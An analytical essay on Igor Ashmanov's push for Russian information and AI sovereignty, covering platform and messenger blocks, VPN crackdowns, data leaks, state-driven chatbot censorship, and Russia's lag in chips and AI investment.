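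### Foreign platforms and the VPNs that reach them

Russia soon began restricting the American platforms that Ashmanov had complained about in 2021. Roskomnadzor blocked Facebook, Twitter and Instagram in March 2022. The authorities reportedly began slowing YouTube in July 2024, and by late December its Russian traffic was at about a fifth of the normal level, according to Mikhail Klimarev, an internet freedom campaigner quoted in Current Time's *YouTube Practically ‘Blocked’ In Russia, Expert Says, As Traffic Plummets*. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) found that by July 2025 these services were largely unreachable without a VPN.

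Roskomnadzor then restricted calls on the messengers WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, blocked WhatsApp completely in February 2026 and announced a block on Telegram from 1 April. The state wants people to use MAX, a domestic messenger that reached 70 million monthly users in December 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *State Duma Lawmaker Rebukes Colleagues for Fueling Telegram Ban Rumors* (2026). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Independence day* (2026) says that Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior Kremlin official, may sincerely believe in a sovereign internet but also has a personal interest in MAX, because his son runs VK, the company that built it.

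Many Russians still use Telegram despite the block. The New Times cites audience figures showing that it averaged 68 million daily users in Russia before the full blocks. Its owner, Pavel Durov, says nearly 65 million still use it every day. Durov has reason to overstate the number, and the two counts may not be comparable. But even if the true number is a third lower, tens of millions of Russians are getting around the block each day. Some soldiers fighting in Ukraine had also openly opposed blocking Telegram, so the opposition is not limited to the Kremlin's critics.

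Roskomnadzor has responded by targeting the tools people use to evade restrictions. It blocked 1.3 million web pages in a year, 59% more than the year before, and VPNs were reportedly the fastest-growing category, according to TechRadar's *Russia’s battle against VPNs is entering a new phase*. In November 2025 it learned to detect VPNs that use the VLESS protocol from indirect signs in their traffic. In early August 2026 it launched one of the broadest waves of VPN blocking so far. CNews' *Нейросети нацелят против россиян. Их обучат выявлять и блокировать VPN* (2026) reported that by October the authorities were considering using AI on a large scale to find and block VPNs.

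It is hard to tell whether the state or VPN users are winning. When the research company MAR Consult asked Russians about VPNs, only 10% were ready to give theirs up, according to CNews' *MAR Consult* (2026). Kolomychenko (2026), in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making*, thinks the regime's scattershot enforcement could lose to the many people who have learned to evade it. But Meduza (2026) reported in July that the number of VPN users was falling, as prices rose and people tired of unstable connections. Even if people want to keep their VPNs, Roskomnadzor can reduce their use by making evasion tedious enough that the less determined stop bothering. Ashmanov would get his domestic audience that way, but people who had given up on foreign platforms because they were hard to reach would not necessarily believe in a national ideology.

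### What changed after 2022

There is good evidence that during the war the state did things Ashmanov had long wanted, but not that he argued more loudly or that officials listened to him more.

Ashmanov certainly went on arguing, as the Swiss sanctions listing indicates, but his speech at the 2018 rally had left him limited room to go further. The evidence for his influence consists of signs of favour, such as the grant to Kribrum and his seat on the Human Rights Council. None of these connects him to a particular decision about a platform or a law.

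The state's policies, however, plainly moved towards his list, and had begun to do so before the invasion. Soldatov (2021), a journalist who writes about the Russian security services, thought in August 2021 that Russia was highly likely to get rid of the global platforms by the end of the year, given the scale of its import substitution effort. He was wrong about Facebook by only a few months. The Atlantic Council's *Russia’s Digital Tech Isolationism* (2024) dates the Kremlin's turn to a security-driven view of the internet to the late 2000s and early 2010s, so the turn was probably under way by the time Ashmanov spoke at iForum.

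The war mainly reduced what Russia stood to lose by expelling Western technology. Before 2022, that would have meant giving up suppliers who were happy to stay. Many of them then left, and the Atlantic Council concluded that Russia had even fewer incentives to stop. Their departure is enough to explain why the state adopted these measures when it did, whether or not Ashmanov influenced anyone in the Kremlin.

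### Leaks at home

Ashmanov also criticises the state. Накануне.RU published the first part of its July 2026 interview with him under a headline saying that the authorities are making a mistake in trying to solve social problems by technical means. The summary below it said that personal data leaks on a massive scale and nobody is held responsible. The headline is too general to show that he opposes blocking, and he may have had other measures in mind, since he has wanted foreign platforms replaced for over a decade.

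The principle, though, fits the messenger restrictions uncomfortably well. Roskomnadzor presented its limits on WhatsApp and Telegram calls as a way to fight fraud, which had become a serious problem (Kolomychenko, *Russia’s Cyberfraud Epidemic Is Now a Political Issue*, 2026). The Kremlin itself has said that blocking foreign messengers for this purpose makes little sense, because scammers use many tools.

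The facts support Ashmanov's concern about leaks. In November 2024 Stanislav Kuznetsov, deputy chairman of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said that about 90% of Russian adults had some personal data in the public domain, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Personal data of 90% of adult Russians publicly available due to leaks* (2024). In its analysis, the bank blamed mostly online shops and medical institutions. Sberbank has an interest in blaming others, but clinics are a plausible source, and Russian clinics are already subject to Russian law. Moving data from California to Moscow doesn't help a patient whose Moscow clinic leaks it, because she needs someone to punish the clinic.

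At a round table in which Ashmanov took part, Fadeyev, the chairman of the council Ashmanov sits on, listed risks including surveillance, weak protection of personal data, cyberfraud and censorship by commercial companies, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia*. That account does not list state censorship among the topics.

Domestic services can also expose their users without a leak. Meduza's *August’s VPN crackdown in Russia ran on data the country’s own apps* (2026) reported that the wave of VPN blocking in August 2026 drew on data that Russian apps had already collected about their users. Russians had given that data to companies within reach of their own government, where the shield was supposed to keep it safe.

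## Why he wants Russian AI and how far he thinks it can go

If a country relies on foreign AI models, the supplier can cut off access, what people type goes abroad, and the answers depend on how the supplier trained the model. Ashmanov's clearest public remarks on these risks are about the answers.

Ashmanov's case for Russian AI follows directly from his older complaint about search engines. A search engine ranks pages but still lets people choose from a list, while a chatbot writes a single reply, and most users never find out what it left out. Anyone who worried about control of search rankings in 2013 therefore has more reason to worry now about who trains chatbots. Ashmanov also has direct experience of the business as a co-founder of the chatbot maker Nanosemantics.

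Others argue for Russian AI because Russia could lose access to foreign models. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sberbank, called a sovereign AI "stack" a strategic response to possible restrictions on foreign models, in this case Chinese ones, according to the Artificial Intelligence Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026). Sberbank would gain from such a policy because it makes GigaChat, one of the main Russian chatbots, but the risk is real. OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia, and a Chinese company could make the same choice.

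Russia could remedy much of this more cheaply than by building its own model. Some developers, including China's DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Russia could run a downloaded copy on its own servers, where no supplier could switch it off and no foreign company would see what users typed. It would risk losing only later versions. The copy's answers would be harder to change, because it keeps its developers' outlook unless someone retrains it. Of the possible worries about foreign AI, this is the one Ashmanov has pressed, and it gives Russia the most reason to train its own models.

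### Alisa, Marusia and the child who should have one answer

In May 2024, at a St Petersburg event on rights and freedoms in the digital age, Valery Fadeyev, chairman of Russia's Human Rights Council, complained about two Russian voice assistants, Yandex's Alisa and VKontakte's Marusia. Neither would say whom the Donbas belongs to or what happened in Bucha, the town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in early 2022. Moscow says the killings were staged. Fadeyev had expected harsh Western propaganda from ChatGPT but found that it gave one side's opinion and then the other's. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants*, he denied that this was about censorship and called it "a fundamental ideological question".

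Ashmanov then confronted Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, pointing out that companies market these assistants as companions for children. He saw no sense in telling a child that one source blames the Russians for Bucha while another calls it an American and Ukrainian fake. "The child should have one answer," he said, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). He would also give teenagers one answer on history.

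Fadeyev and Ashmanov both attacked Yandex, but they wanted different things from it. Fadeyev presented ChatGPT's two-sided reply as better than silence, while Ashmanov objected to that kind of reply.

Kraynov answered that Yandex could make mistakes on some topics but risked criminal prosecution on others. If Alisa had answered badly, he said, "we would have most likely been banned altogether". Since March 2022, people in Russia have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false" information about the army. A language model generates each reply anew, so its developers cannot guarantee that a reworded question will get the same answer. Refusal is the easiest response to make reliable. But earlier that month Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about American laws on seizing Russian assets and about the Ukrainian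 nationalist Stepan Bandera.

Ashmanov has a point about small children, since a seven-year-old cannot weigh rival versions of a massacre, and parents and schools already settle on one account of many things. But a teenager will eventually come across the other version on a phone, and may then stop trusting the source that hid it. Alisa also cannot always tell who is asking, so a speaker in the family kitchen that gives the children one answer will probably give their parents the same one.

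What that one answer would be matters even more. The UN human rights office documented the killing of dozens of civilians in Bucha, so there is a plain answer, but giving it could send someone at Yandex to prison. Children's need for clarity doesn't justify giving them the official version instead.

### Why Alisa fails his test

Sovereign AI usually means AI models that a country can build, run and govern without depending on foreign suppliers. Chips aside, Alisa came close to that in 2024. A Russian company had built it, and the state governed it so effectively that the company blocked it from discussing dangerous topics as a precaution. Ashmanov was still dissatisfied, because he thinks a sovereign model must also give the right answers. He thus applies the ideological part of information sovereignty to AI.

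Someone then has to write the answers. The government could publish approved wording on Bucha and the Donbas and promise not to prosecute companies that use it. Without such a promise, companies have to guess cautiously at what is safe.

Russian chatbots avoid much more than Bucha. Mironenko, in *How Russia is losing the AI race*, says that they cannot discuss the war, LGBT rights or criticism of Putin, and that Sberbank runs a special censorship model so strict that GigaChat is "simply unusable". That sounds exaggerated for a product with real customers, but the mechanism is plausible, because a filter that must never miss a forbidden topic will also block many harmless ones. People who keep running into refusals may try ChatGPT through a VPN and get a foreign answer instead.

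UNITED24 Media (2026), a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, describes a 2026 draft bill from Russia's digital ministry under which only domestic companies could develop and train "sovereign" and "national" models, using Russian data. Even Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company, headed by Putin's close ally Igor Sechin, objected that building models in isolation from the global technology ecosystem was technically unworkable. The ministry separately proposed rules that could lead to bans or limits on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to a Reuters report cited by UNITED24 Media.

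Putin wants to go at least as far as the bill. According to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026), he demanded at a Kremlin meeting in April that developers carry out the full cycle of building and training foundation models (large, general-purpose models) without regard to foreign algorithm libraries. Taken literally, that would rule out PyTorch, the open-source library that began at Meta and that AI developers use worldwide. Russia could keep its existing copy, as it can with Linux, but rewriting PyTorch from scratch would take up engineers who could be improving the models.

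Even a model that met all these conditions might not satisfy Ashmanov. The Russian-language internet contains both accounts of what happened in Bucha, because Russian journalists in exile write in Russian. A company that trained only on Russian text would still have to decide which account its model gives.

The Human Rights Council has since suggested another way to protect children. Vedomosti's *В СПЧ предложили запретить нейросетям имитировать дружбу с детьми* (2026) reported on 30 November that the council had proposed a law forbidding AI systems from imitating friendly conversation with users. If that became law, companies could no longer sell an assistant as a child's companion, and Ashmanov would lose his best reason for demanding that it give a single answer.

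### What "asymmetric" might mean

Ashmanov told Накануне.RU in July 2026 that Russia would not catch up with the United States in AI and needed "asymmetric" actions. After Ronald Reagan announced a missile shield in 1983, Soviet scientists advised against building a matching one and proposed cheaper ways to defeat it, which they called an asymmetric response. Ashmanov presumably means something similar, a way for the weaker side to avoid a contest it would lose, but the summary of the interview gives no example of such an action.

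He was more candid than the Kremlin. Later in July Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told a youth forum that Russia was among the leaders in developing neural networks and would narrow the gap with the United States, according to Lenta.ru's *В Кремле пообещали сократить отставание от США в одной сфере* (2026). Peskov was speaking to encourage students, and both his claim and Ashmanov's can be true if the gap narrows without closing. But a government that expects to narrow the gap will probably spend differently from one that has given up on catching up.

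By December at least one senior official sounded closer to Ashmanov. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration, told an investment forum that Russia should stay out of the "mad race" of AI budgets, in which Western companies invest without knowing where the returns will come from. In the same speech, reported in Коммерсантъ's *Орешкин призвал не включаться в «безумную гонку» бюджетов ИИ* (2026), he named AI models among the things in which Russia needs sovereignty.

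Other Russians have suggested cheaper strategies. The Vedomosti column *Ремень безопасности для ИИ* ("A seat belt for AI", 2026) proposes "trusted" AI as a Russian speciality. That would suit a country with a strong security industry, but foreign buyers would have to trust a supplier that answers to the FSB. Pantserev's *Технологии искусственного интеллекта как основа обеспечения технологического суверенитета* (2026) considers how the countries of the Eurasian Economic Union could build AI that does not depend on Western technology. Russia already has most of the union's people and AI companies, so the other members would add little computing power.

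### Chips, money and people

The makers of Russia's main models admit that they are behind. According to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026), German Gref, the head of Sberbank, told a cybersecurity conference on 29 September 2026 that developing Russian AI was very difficult in present conditions. Kraynov, whom Ashmanov had confronted two years earlier, agreed. A second BFM.ru report said that speakers expected the gap with the United States and China to widen for lack of computing power. Sberbank and Yandex would both benefit if the state bought them more chips, but companies do not usually advertise that their products lag.

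In September 2025, industry leaders put the gap at about six months, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). Valery Babushkin, who wrote a book on machine learning design, told Mironenko's outlet, The Bell, that Russia was "about a generation and a half" behind. Months and model generations are hard to compare, so these estimates don't establish whether the gap has grown.

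Money explains part of it. The state will spend 30 billion roubles on AI over three years, according to *Artificial Intelligence as a Weapon of the Kremlin* (2026) by the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, a Ukrainian advocacy group. That is about $355 million at the late-September exchange rate. Mironenko puts the price of an advanced graphics processor, the type of chip used to train AI models, at $30,000 to $40,000. The whole sum would buy roughly 9,000 to 12,000 of them, and fewer in practice, because Russian buyers pay extra to bring them in through third countries. American companies put hundreds of thousands of such chips in a single data centre. Sberbank and Yandex also invest their own money, so Russia's total is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the comparison.

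Russia cannot make these chips itself. Ignatov and Kerimi (2025), in *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, call its production of electronic components negligible by global standards. The government's strategy is to reach the 5-nanometre process eventually, which TSMC was already using for mass production in 2020. In early 2025 Russia had six machines in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, and the highest, owned by Yandex, was 75th. Participation is voluntary and many companies leave out their AI clusters, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

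Ignatov and Kerimi also found some strengths, including cheap internet access and about 17,000 new AI graduates between 2021 and 2023. But estimates of how many IT specialists emigrated after the invasion range from 20,000 to 100,000, and Mironenko's sources knew people from Yandex's language-model team who had joined OpenAI.

The gap may also keep widening. On the radio station Говорит Москва, the researcher Vladimir Rubtsov argued that more computing power allows more experiments, which produce stronger models, which help build the next ones (*Эксперт предупредил о рисках для РФ из‑за отставания в сфере ИИ*, 2026). If Rubtsov is right, Ashmanov's forecast is somewhat mild, because Russia will fall further behind each year even if it keeps improving.

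AI is a harder case for Ashmanov than search was. In 2013 he could ask Russians to prefer Yandex to Google without giving up much, since Yandex was about as good. By 2026 he was conceding that Russia would not match the American models. He could still answer that a weaker model under Russian control is better than a stronger one that someone else can withdraw or slant. That may well be right for a ministry or a power grid, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a scan has less reason to accept the weaker model.

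### The argument over sovereign AI

Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin supports Ashmanov's premise that dependence on foreign AI threatens the country. In October 2026 he said that Russia's digital sovereignty and competitiveness depended on creating its own AI technology, according to Vedomosti's *Мишустин назвал создание технологий ИИ вопросом суверенитета* (2026). Competitiveness requires better AI than sovereignty does, because a mediocre Russian model could give the government independence but would not help a Russian engineering firm whose foreign rivals use something better.

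Two days later Vedomosti ran *Планка вместо списка* (2026), "A bar instead of a list", a column on how mandatory sovereign AI would protect the country. It starts from Ashmanov's premise about dependence and adds a mandate. The title suggests a standard for products to meet, which would be better than a register of approved products if the standard measured quality as well as origin.

In September the same newspaper had published *Суверенитет без изоляции* (2026), "Sovereignty without isolation", which argues that Russia should combine its own models with access to foreign ones. It accepts that Russia needs its own models but disputes the idea that using foreign ones is already a loss of independence. A ministry could run on GigaChat while a chemist used whichever model worked best, with a Russian model to fall back on if a foreign one became unavailable. This would deal well with the risk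 of losing access and, if sensitive work stays on Russian models, fairly well with the risk to data. Ashmanov would dislike it because children could use the foreign models too.

Another September column, *Интеллект на службе* (2026), argues that Russia gains more from using AI than from racing to build models. This is consistent with Ashmanov's pessimism about catching up. Whether it is also consistent with his view of dependence depends on whose models Russian companies use. Kirill Chernovol, quoted in the Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol*, is a little more hopeful. He sees an American and Chinese duopoly in generative AI but thinks Russia could join the second rank.

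In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Kiselev (2026) agrees with Ashmanov that Russia will not catch up but disagrees with him about almost everything else. Kiselev blames the war, sanctions and emigration, and, more fundamentally, weak property rights, courts that are not independent and a lack of political competition. He calls GigaChat a niche product made for the domestic market, especially the state. VK has had state support and little competition, yet its shares have lost more than 80% of their value in five years.

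Kiselev's most telling example is Nebius, which Yandex founder Arkady Volozh set up in the Netherlands. In 2025 it signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that a company based in Russia could never have won that contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global corporation wants Russian state agencies to have access to its clients' data. If he is right, the state control that Ashmanov regards as protection also drives away customers who could pay for Russian AI. Ignatov, who works at a Russian state academy, and Kerimi similarly expect that treating AI as a security matter will tighten the state's control over it and leave less room for anyone else to develop it.

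China is a problem for Kiselev's argument. He writes that regimes in which a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation, but he also names DeepSeek alongside ChatGPT as transforming the global economy. Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so weak institutions alone cannot explain why Russia is behind. Ashmanov, who has held China up as an example, could say this proves his point. But banning ChatGPT cannot give Russia China's other advantages: a population about ten times Russia's, a domestic electronics industry and many companies competing to build the best model.
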